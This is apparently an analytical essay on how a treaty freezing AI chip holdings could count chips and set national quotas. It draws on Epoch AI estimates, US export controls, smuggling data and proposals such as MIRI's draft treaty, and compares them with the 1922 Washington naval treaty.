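Anyone can look up a chip's peak speed, but like tonnage it misses a good deal. A chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used an index that allows for this by estimating how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs a finished AI model on long tasks. By this index, world capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia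 chips after the H100's. Blackwell chips made up half the stock by peak speed and about 73 per cent by the index, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index is a modelled estimate, however, and in a test with the AI model Kimi K3 one Blackwell chip reached only about half its predicted output.

Each country's share also depends on the unit. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter's summary of import data, puts China's share of the chips supplied since 2022 at 18 per cent by number but less than 10 per cent by computing power. The inference index would probably lower China's share further, since US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying Blackwell chips. Negotiators could have a long dispute over the unit, as Hughes and Katō did over unfinished ships.

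### How many chips there are and who holds them

In 1921, experts from three navies compared figures and found little to dispute. Nobody has comparable figures for chips, and even official bodies use data from private researchers. Federal Reserve staff (2026), for example, took their data on national AI computing clusters from Epoch AI and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that vendors had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of chips by the end of 2025, three times the total of a year earlier. Epoch AI also breaks these chips down by owner in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and by user, for the five American developers with the most computing power, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table gives millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

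| Company | Owned | Used to develop and run its AI models | 90 per cent interval for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| SpaceXAI | about 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 | no estimate | no estimate |

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

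The best figures for countries come from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the computing power supplied since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself.

These estimates are much rougher than an attaché's count of ships in a harbour. Most of the sales figures have an uncertainty interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The researchers are most confident in their Nvidia figures, because Nvidia publishes its revenue, and least confident in their figures for Amazon's own chips.

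### Owner, user or country

A count by owner would give Google a quarter of the world's AI chips and OpenAI almost none, although OpenAI probably used more chips than any other developer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, ownership and use differ so much because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, while Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers.

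A count by user would assign chips to the people using them to build AI models, and that use is presumably what a freeze would be trying to limit. But rental contracts change quickly. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. That deal would have moved Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI's quota to Anthropic's between one year's count and the next, although the chips stayed in place.

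States could also count the chips on their own soil. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain and Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam, it links companies to one position and territory to four. Liu and Turobov add that neither link alone shows that the government is in control.

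Oracle's data centre at Batam in Indonesia probably has Chinese tenants, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Its chips would be American if counted by owner, Indonesian if counted by territory and Chinese if counted by user.

The three rules also differ in how easily other states could check them. Inspectors can visit a building, and a government has authority over what stands on its territory, so a count by country is most like counting ships in port. Sellers' invoices record the first buyer, which helps with a count by owner. A count by user depends on private contracts, and a customer can hide behind an intermediary. Counting by country and making each host report its large tenants seems most workable, though it would give Malaysia or Indonesia a large quota that foreign companies would use.

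By one estimate, a count by user would give China over a quarter more computing power than a count that leaves out the chips its companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the computing power available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. Chips rented in other countries made up about a million of that.

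### What "built and building" could mean

Chips on their way into service pass through stages much as ships did, so Hughes's counting rule suggests a credit for each:

| What to count | Size | Nearest thing in 1921 | Credit under Hughes's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed and running | 12–16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | A completed ship | Full |
| Chips delivered but idle | 4–8 million at the end of 2025 | A ship afloat without all its guns | Most of its size |
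| Chips on order | No public total | A ship ordered but not laid down | None, or very little |
| Data centres under construction | Partial lists, with little on China | A dock for a ship not yet built | None |
| Chip factories | Enough output to double the stock in about nine months | A shipyard | None |

The figures for idle chips depend on how long buyers take to install them. If installation takes three months, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million. If it takes six months, the figure drops to about 12 million. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Vendors also book some sales when they deliver chips to a server assembler, well before a data centre gets them. Neither figure includes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold. A count of installed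 chips would fall between a fifth and two fifths below a count of chips sold.

Orders are harder to count, because several companies can have contracts for the same chip. A cloud company orders it from Nvidia, and an AI developer leases it. OpenAI told a court that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, but most of that money goes to renting chips that other firms own. A freeze that counted both the order and the lease would count these chips twice. Buyers and lenders can also withdraw from a deal. ChinaTalk reports that in early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials objected.

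For a data centre under construction, the negotiators would know the planned power supply but would have to guess which chips would use it. OpenAI had about 0.64 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of power capacity at the end of 2024 and about 0.92 million a year later, because its newer chips did more work with the same electricity. The same unfinished building would therefore have received over 40 per cent more credit in the second year. Credit for construction would also favour the countries that announce their projects. A Federal Reserve chart of planned clusters up to 2030, for example, omits China for lack of information.

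Factories matter far more for chips than shipyards did for battleships. At two capital ships a year, Japan's yards would have needed five years to build the ten its navy kept. At the latest growth rate, the world's chip factories double the existing stock of H100-equivalents in about nine months. A party that kept its factories running could leave a freeze and double its stock within a year, so a freeze on chips would have to cover production as well. Setting factory quotas would be awkward, though, because the company that designs a chip often has another company make it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the advanced processors, memory and packaging that the leading designers use, and those inputs could be easier to limit than finished chips.

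### An invented example

Suppose three parties have the following chips, in any unit. The last three columns show each party's share of the total if orders get no credit, half credit or full credit.

| | Installed | On order | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 83.3% | 77.6% | 75.0% |
| B | 10 | 20 | 13.9% | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| C | 2 | 8 | 2.8% | 5.2% | 6.3% |

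If a freeze counts a fraction f of orders, C's share is (2 + 8f) ÷ (72 + 88f). If it counts half of them, C has 2 + 4 = 6 of 116, or 5.2 per cent.

C gains the most because it has ordered four times what it has installed, while A has ordered only as much as it has installed. Any credit for orders favors the fastest-growing state or firm, whatever its size. In 1921 the fastest-growing naval power was the United States, which had more tonnage under construction than it planned to keep in service. With chips, the latecomers could easily be the ones growing fastest.

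Parties could also abuse credit for orders. If C doubles its orders to 16 the week before the count, its share rises to 8.3 per cent with half credit and to 10.7 per cent with full credit, even if it never pays for the chips. A and B would want to inflate their own orders in response. The parties could limit this by counting an order only in proportion to the money the buyer has already paid, so a 10 per cent deposit would earn 10 per cent credit.

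### Moving the base date by a year

Counting orders in full gives the same shares as waiting until they have all arrived and then counting only installed chips. In the example, the total stock would by then have grown 2.2-fold, from 72 to 160. The real stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

Growth in AI computing capacity has slowed but is still very fast. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of all the capacity the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

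The American share of the stock at different dates can be calculated from the American share of each year's additions and the growth of the stock. Banyan Hill puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The stock tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the chips in existence at the end of that year had been added since it began.

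| Base date | United States | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 60–63% | 37–40% |
| End of 2025 | 68–69% | 31–32% |
| Middle of 2026 | 72% | 28% |

Moving the base date from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 would have cut the rest of the world's share by about a fifth, and the share of a country that bought no chips during 2025 by two thirds. OpenAI's use grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents that year, so its share of all the chips sold would have risen from about 6 to 9 per cent.

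Even a few months' difference in the base date matters. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world adds 27 per cent to its chip stock in three months. In the same time, a shipyard in 1921 could build about a twelfth of a capital ship. If governments announced a conference without setting a base date in the past, every buyer would have a strong reason to hurry. With a past date, however, the parties would have to reconstruct holdings from sales records, and an error of 1.5 times in either direction is as large as five months of growth.

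Chips also wear out much sooner than ships. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI chip lasts three to six years, while the negotiators of 1922 expected a capital ship to last about twenty. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, notes that Meta writes off most of its servers over 5.5 years, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. While chips are scarce, owners have good reason to keep old ones running.

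Retirements hardly affect the count today because so few chips are old, but they would matter more once the stock stopped growing. After a year of 2.6-fold growth, 62 per cent of the chips are less than a year old. Under a freeze, these would reach the end of their lives within about a year of each other, three to six years after the base date. Owners of AI chips would face the British navy's replacement problem on a much larger scale, and the parties would need rules for replacement almost as soon as they had finished counting.

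### How export controls shape the count

Since 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips its companies can sell to China, so a count of existing strength would reflect American policy as well as Chinese demand. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Nvidia's official sales to China had stopped after Washington tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China, at least by rated speed. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

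The latest American decisions both loosen and tighten export controls. Since January 2026 Washington has considered applications to sell China the H200, a more advanced chip than the H20. According to ServerNews, the exporter has to show that the sale does not come at the expense of American customers, the Chinese buyer has to adopt procedures for obeying the controls, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.

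On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule on rented chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre outside China that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The rule identifies customers by their ultimate parent company, so in effect it counts computing power by user. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's computing power, and about a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. The bureau also returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies, for 1.12 million H200s that they wanted to install in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as Chinese companies rent abroad in total.

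These applications show the limits of giving credit for orders. In the invented example, C gained from this credit because its orders were large for its size. China's companies also want far more chips than they have, but American officials can refuse the licences, so one party to the freeze would decide how much another had on order. If refused applications counted, China would have a reason to apply for millions of chips it never expected to receive.

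A count of openly bought chips would miss smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the chips that Chinese companies bought openly raises their share from just over 5 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent, and the full range of estimates gives a share of about 7 to 13 per cent. Trade statistics give some idea of how much goes unrecorded. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

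Raising China's quota to credit its smuggled chips would reward people who broke US law, but it would give China a reason to declare them. Without that credit, China would have every reason to keep them hidden, and hundreds of thousands of chips would stay outside the freeze. Crediting them is probably the better choice for a treaty meant to limit the total, though it would be very hard to defend in Congress.

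China could also argue, as France did in 1921, that its existing strength was unusually low for reasons it could not control. Hughes made an allowance for France, but American negotiators might find it harder to make one for China, because their own government imposed the export controls to hold down China's stock of chips.

The controls also make a later base date more favorable to the United States. The Institute for Progress expects China's computing power to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, 1.9 times the 2026 figure. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, China's share would fall by about a quarter that year, so China would do better with an early date. The size of the fall depends on how strictly Washington enforces its rules. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, considers both bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and predicts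 a policy in between. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will apply the November rule firmly. If it does not, China's stock will grow faster and a later date will reduce its share less.

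## What chip quotas based on present holdings would do to latecomers

Most published plans for limiting AI computing power restrict what people may do with chips without specifying how many chips each country may have. Some would still favour current owners, who would keep their chips while the supply of new ones shrank.

### Who gets how much under the published plans

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed international agreements. Four set numerical thresholds, none of which is a quota for a country, and the other four concentrate on verification and leave the numbers open. The thresholds for a training run, the calculation that produces an AI model, range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Two proposals also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the speed of 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips.

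The strictest threshold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and its articles on chips work as follows:

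- Within 120 days, every group of connected chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared and monitored site. Owners keep their chips.
- An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can limit the world's yearly output of AI chips to replacements and "modest expansion".
- Members can normally sell chips to one another, but selling them the equipment to make chips needs the consent of the whole Council.
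- Members normally refuse to sell either to states outside the treaty.

These articles contain no national quotas, but in practice they come close to grandfathering, because present owners keep their chips and everyone else competes for a limited supply of new ones. A latecomer with money could buy some, but it could not equip a factory if either the United States or China objected. The training ban does not favor present owners, since a country with two million chips would face the same ceiling as one with twenty thousand. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead in AI. They cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent for declared inventories and for limits below what states already have, but they do not use its ratio in these articles.

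Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories negotiate an agreement. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then agree limits on computing with the signatories. Other countries would face export controls until they joined, after which they could get technical help. Aguirre chooses the negotiators by their factories, much as the Americans chose theirs by fleet size, but sets no national shares.

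The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would find nearly all existing chips, take joint control of new production and move the chips to data centres that both could audit. Countries would cap their computing hardware production, companies would buy tradable permits at auction, and governments would pay the revenue to their citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that ownership would stay with a narrow group even though more people would share the proceeds.

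Plan A's worldwide ceilings for running AI models come to about 100 billion H100-equivalents, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical reply. That is some 5,000 times what vendors had sold by the end of 2025, so the plan is not a freeze, and a country's share of future production would matter far more than its present holdings. One commenter on the announcement preferred heavy limits on the supply of chips, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years. Present holdings would matter much more under those limits.

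The closest thing to national chip quotas has been the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes. Eighteen countries had unrestricted access to advanced chips, China and other embargoed countries were effectively banned from buying them, and all others could buy up to various caps. The tiers depended on US policy towards each country, not on how many chips it held. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports that the November 2026 export rule rescinds it.

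The US government has also set a ratio for one chip, the H200. Under rules from January 2026, Chinese customers can buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* calculates that this could allow as many as two million sales.

### The case for present holdings

Hughes defended existing strength partly by arguing that governments already knew the facts. This argument is weak for chips, because estimates of who holds them are very rough. Governments publish their population and output every year, and although these figures have errors too, they are easier to check than chip holdings.

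His other argument, that claims of need never end, still has force. Every government can describe a future in which it needs more computing power for its hospitals, army or companies. A count of existing chips would at least give the talks a starting point.

The best argument for basing quotas on present holdings is that the largest holder might accept them. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so a treaty without it would achieve little. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because he thought America had to stay ahead of China. A president with that view could much more easily defend quotas that kept the American lead than quotas that gave it away.

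Quotas set at present holdings would also spare the US government a fight over property. Scher and colleagues note that the United States might have to use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation, just to move chips into monitored sites. A quota below present holdings would also force owners to sell or destroy chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, stresses that laboratories and data centres are private, that courts decide property claims and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

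It is much less certain that the companies would agree. *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1's unofficial digest of Plan A, quotes the plan's creators as expecting strong opposition from the leading AI companies. The stock of chips tripled in 2025, and a company that planned to triple its own again would see a freeze as a large loss even if it kept every chip. The Washington evidence is fairly strong and discouraging. Britain and Japan accepted their existing rank because they could not afford a naval race, and Congress did not want to pay for one, but the largest buyers of chips are still raising their spending.

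### A lead that export controls helped create

AI Frontiers puts American computing power at nine to twelve times China's. On the Washington scale, with the United States at 5, quotas based on present holdings would give China about 0.4 to 0.6. Japan got 3, and France and Italy got 1.67 each.

Part of this gap is the result of American policy. Anthropic, in a post on American leadership in AI, calls the export controls "incredibly successful" at limiting China's supply, though it competes with Chinese developers and favours the controls, so it is not a neutral judge. A freeze would make the controls' effect permanent. Japan had chosen how many ships to build before Hughes counted its fleet, whereas American officials have refused to let China buy chips it applied for.

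Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to restrict trade to get China to agree. Japan's experience supports their first point. Japan's share was ten percentage points below what its navy wanted, and that gap gave the treaty's opponents a cause for twelve years. China's gap would be far larger. The evidence is only moderately strong, because Japan's navy also had other reasons to turn against the treaty.

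A country can accept second place if it expects to fall further behind. Katō Tomosaburō reasoned this way in 1921, and the case for Plan A is similar. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan's creators think China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China sees itself as losing. He puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists industries where China leads, including electricity, batteries and robots. One of the plan's creators replied that whichever side is behind has more reason to want a deal. This is probably right, but it is an argument for a tie, and a freeze at ten to one would offer China much less.

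China's models are also less far behind than the chip ratio suggests. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a gap of nine to twelve times in computing power equals a little over two years of progress, yet they expect that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if American companies stopped. Under a freeze, China could therefore keep its models fairly close in quality to American ones, but it would have far fewer chips to run them for its companies and government.

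### Buying before the base date

Suppose a treaty fixes the world total at K chips and divides it according to each party's share of the stock on the base date. A party that holds h chips out of a total of T gets a quota of

K × h ÷ T

and one more chip raises this quota by about (K ÷ T) × (1 − h ÷ T). If K equals T, a party with 80 per cent of the stock gains only a fifth of a chip for each one it buys, because most of the purchase dilutes its own share. A party with 5 per cent gains 0.95 of a chip. The incentive is different if the treaty simply lets everyone keep what they have on the day. Each extra chip then adds a whole chip to the buyer's quota, whatever its size.

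Fixing the total number of chips, much as the Americans fixed total tonnage in 1921, would weaken the largest holder's reason to stockpile but hardly affect the latecomers'. Latecomers might still be unable to stockpile, since they have less money and some of them need American licences. If every party doubled its stock, their shares would stay the same and the money spent on the extra chips would be wasted.

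The reward for buying early would also last longer than the chip. Under a treaty that stayed in force for more than thirteen years, as Washington's did, the owner of a chip bought the week before the base date could replace it two to four times.

Hughes prevented a rush by announcing his plan and its cutoff date in the same speech. Chip buyers have had more warning. Goldstein and Salib note that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all publicly called for slower development. The 120 days in MIRI's draft would give buyers more time. If the world's chip stock kept growing at the rate it did in the year to mid-2026, it would rise by over a third in that period unless the Executive Council had already limited output.

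If the treaty counted chips by territory, governments could also rush to add them before the base date. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that governments attract data centres with faster reviews of projects that meet conditions such as clean energy, instead of tax cuts and energy subsidies. These reviews would also be a cheap way to raise a country's count in time.

The quota that Britain granted Germany in 1935, after Germany had begun to rearm, is the clearest naval evidence that a state can benefit from building first. A state that bought chips while others negotiated could hope for the same treatment, especially if the others wanted it to sign.

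### Reasons to stay out

A state outside the treaty in the 1920s, such as Spain after the Rome meeting, lost little by refusing a quota, because it could still order battleships from shipyards in the treaty countries.

Chips are different because so few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors. One company makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three dominate the memory market. If those suppliers refused to sell, an outside state could not buy many chips elsewhere. It might still rent computing power, under monitoring, from data centres in member states, though the draft's commentary suggests that members could ban this as well. The Washington evidence on outsiders is therefore weak for most states, though stronger for China, which designs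 and makes some of its own chips.

The states with the most to lose are those that have started to build but hold few chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, lists Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as countries that had staked their AI ambitions on getting more computing power. Malaysia was on track to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. CSIS rejects one possible defence of the Diffusion Rule's caps, that few of the capped countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. Quotas based on present holdings would rest on the same assumption.

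Latecomer governments can now seek AI technology from both the United States and China. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes American policy as tighter review of chip exports combined with the sale of complete packages of American AI technology. UA.News reports that the United States will now require separate licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for chips meant for companies based in the United States. According to Hsiao, Xi Jinping offered developing countries a Chinese-led network for open-source AI at a summit in New Delhi in September 2026.

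A treaty run jointly by Washington and Beijing would end much of this competition for partners. Plan A would give other states data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces, in exchange for following rules they would have almost no vote on. hardlyworking1 quotes a version in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each rival could seize the other's chips if the deal collapsed. Some small states might well accept the money, jobs and share in the new economy that hosts would receive. But Astral Codex Ten calls the offer to other countries "a nice gesture" and not strictly necessary, so a government that wants its own computing capacity would have reason to worry about relying on it.

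### Other ways to divide the same total

The table compares quotas based on present holdings with three other rules, using four invented countries and a fixed world total of 100 units of computing power. Countries A, B and C hold 80, 15 and 5 units, and D has none. The population and output figures are also invented.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
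| Present holdings, with 5 per cent reserved for new entrants | 76 | 14.25 | 4.75 | 5 |
| Converging on equal shares over ten years, at year five | 52.5 | 20 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Population | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Output | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

A quota system could include a reserve for new entrants. Each holder would give up 5 per cent of its quota, and D could claim the 5 units set aside. A would not have to destroy any chips. If chips last five years, about 16 of its 80 units wear out each year, and it could reach its new quota by not replacing 4 of them. Oddly, C, which already has a few chips, would end up with fewer than D, which had none, so the reserve would have to be open to small holders as well.

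The European Union's emissions market, which opened in 2005, uses such a reserve. At first governments gave existing plants most of their permits free, largely according to past emissions, and kept some back for new plants. Their estimates of those emissions were too high, and the price of a permit fell almost to zero in 2007. In 2013 the EU moved away from allocating permits purely by past emissions. It set aside up to 5 per cent of all permits for new entrants and gave existing industry free permits according to the performance of the most efficient plants. Chip negotiators would start with equally poor data, so they too might set the total too high.

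*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes emissions trading for AI, but only for the computing used to run models for consumers. It calls a cap on all AI development harsh and unrealistic. It also describes credit schemes, which give each company a baseline without capping the total, so emissions can keep rising as the economy grows. A latecomer would find such a scheme easier to accept, but it would not stop a race.

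The main difficulty with a reserve for latecomers is its size. Five per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be about a million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than ByteDance and Alibaba alone applied to install in Southeast Asia. In the Washington system, the closest equivalent was the 70,000 tons that France and Italy could each lay down in 1927 and 1929. They left it unused until the 1930s, which suggests that reserved capacity can reassure a latecomer without adding much to the race at first. The evidence is thin, since neither country could afford battleships in the 1920s.

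If shares converge, C's rises by 2 points a year, from 5 to 25, while A's falls by 5.5 points a year, from 80 to 25. Climate negotiators call this idea contraction and convergence, in which national emissions move towards equal amounts per person by an agreed date.

Convergence suits chips better than ships because chips wear out quickly. A country can lower its holding without destroying anything if its quota falls each year by no more than the amount that wears out. If chips last five years, 16 of A's units wear out in the first year and its quota falls by only 5.5, so it can still buy 10.5 new ones. If they lasted twenty years, like a battleship, only 4 units would wear out and A would have to scrap another 1.5. In practice, retirements would be more uneven, since most of today's chips are new and will wear out at about the same time.

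If the American H200 ratio covered every chip, it could quickly narrow the gap between American and Chinese holdings. Suppose the United States holds 10 units and China 1, and in each of the next five years the United States buys 2 units and China buys 1. If all the original chips have worn out by the end, the United States holds 10 units and China 5. China has gone from a tenth of the American level to half without the United States retiring any chips early. The actual rule covers a single, older model, so it will do much less.

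The Washington replacement tables would similarly have brought the British and American fleets to equal tonnage. This is weak evidence that a large convergence is feasible, because the change was small and Britain had already accepted equality. The treaty fixed a constant ratio between the United States and Japan.

Quotas based on population or output would change the result far more. In the example, A would keep 10 units by population and 40 by output. For the United States, with about 4 per cent of the world's people, a population quota would mean giving up well over nine tenths of its computing power, and no American government would sign it. A mixed rule is easier to imagine. If present holdings counted for half, and population and output for a quarter each, A would get 52.5 units, B 22.5, and C and D 12.5 each.

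Quotas based on economic output would have hurt Japan, the latecomer of 1921, by giving it two or three capital ships instead of nine. They would help China, whose economy is well over half the size of America's at market prices. On the Washington scale, where America has 5, output would give China about 3 and present holdings about half a point. The comparison is strong evidence that quotas based on existing strength do not always disadvantage a latecomer. Japan benefited because it had built far more ships than its economy could sustain, while China would lose because it has far fewer chips than it could pay for.

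Regular reviews would reduce a latecomer's shortfall but give the treaty more chances to fail. Suppose C holds 5 units and thinks it should have 20 to match its share of output. Under a fixed fifteen-year treaty it is 15 units short every year, or 225 unit-years in all. If a review every three years closes a third of the remaining gap, the total shortfall is about 117 unit-years, roughly half as much. But if each review has a one in ten chance of ending the treaty, a treaty with four reviews has about a 66 per cent chance of lasting the fifteen years.

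Astral Codex Ten argues from the record of nuclear treaties that no AI deal will last indefinitely. The two START agreements between Washington and Moscow held for some decades and had expired by 2026, while the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A short term for chip quotas would fit that record, and it would also suit the pace of change in chips, since a count of holdings can be badly out of date a year later.

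The strongest evidence from the Washington system is about reviews of the ratios, because the naval powers held them. The London conference of 1930 improved Japan's share in smaller warships, but it also set off a political fight that the treaty's supporters in the Japanese navy eventually lost. The review was not the only cause of their defeat.

A review also needs a way to settle disagreements. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A offers only bargaining and threats between two presidents, and doubts that either country would let other states cast the deciding vote. In MIRI's draft, each member of the Executive Council can block a change. The 1922 treaty also let each party block changes, and Japan left when the others refused it parity.
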